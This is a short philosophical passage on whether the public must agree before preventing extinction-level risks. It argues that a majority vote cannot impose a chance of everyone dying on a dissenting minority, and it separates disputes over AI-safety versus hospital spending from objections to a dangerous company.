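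Agreement to put prevention first doesn't have to be unanimous. Someone who thinks extinction would be good can refuse to donate to prevention, but he has no right to endanger his neighbours. Suppose 90% of people voted to accept a 10% chance of everyone dying in exchange for faster medical progress. The other 10% would still have a serious complaint, since most people don't think a majority may risk a minority's lives just because it has more votes. An anti-realist also doesn't need anyone's agreement to object to a company that might kill her daughter.

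Even citizens who agree on all the facts may disagree about how much to spend on prevention. One may want another billion dollars for AI safety and another may want it for hospitals, because they give different weights to a small chance of disaster and a certain benefit. Without a universal good to settle which weights are correct, a fair vote may be the best way to decide. If the vote favors hospitals, the anti-realist can accept the budget and still demand that the government stop the company.
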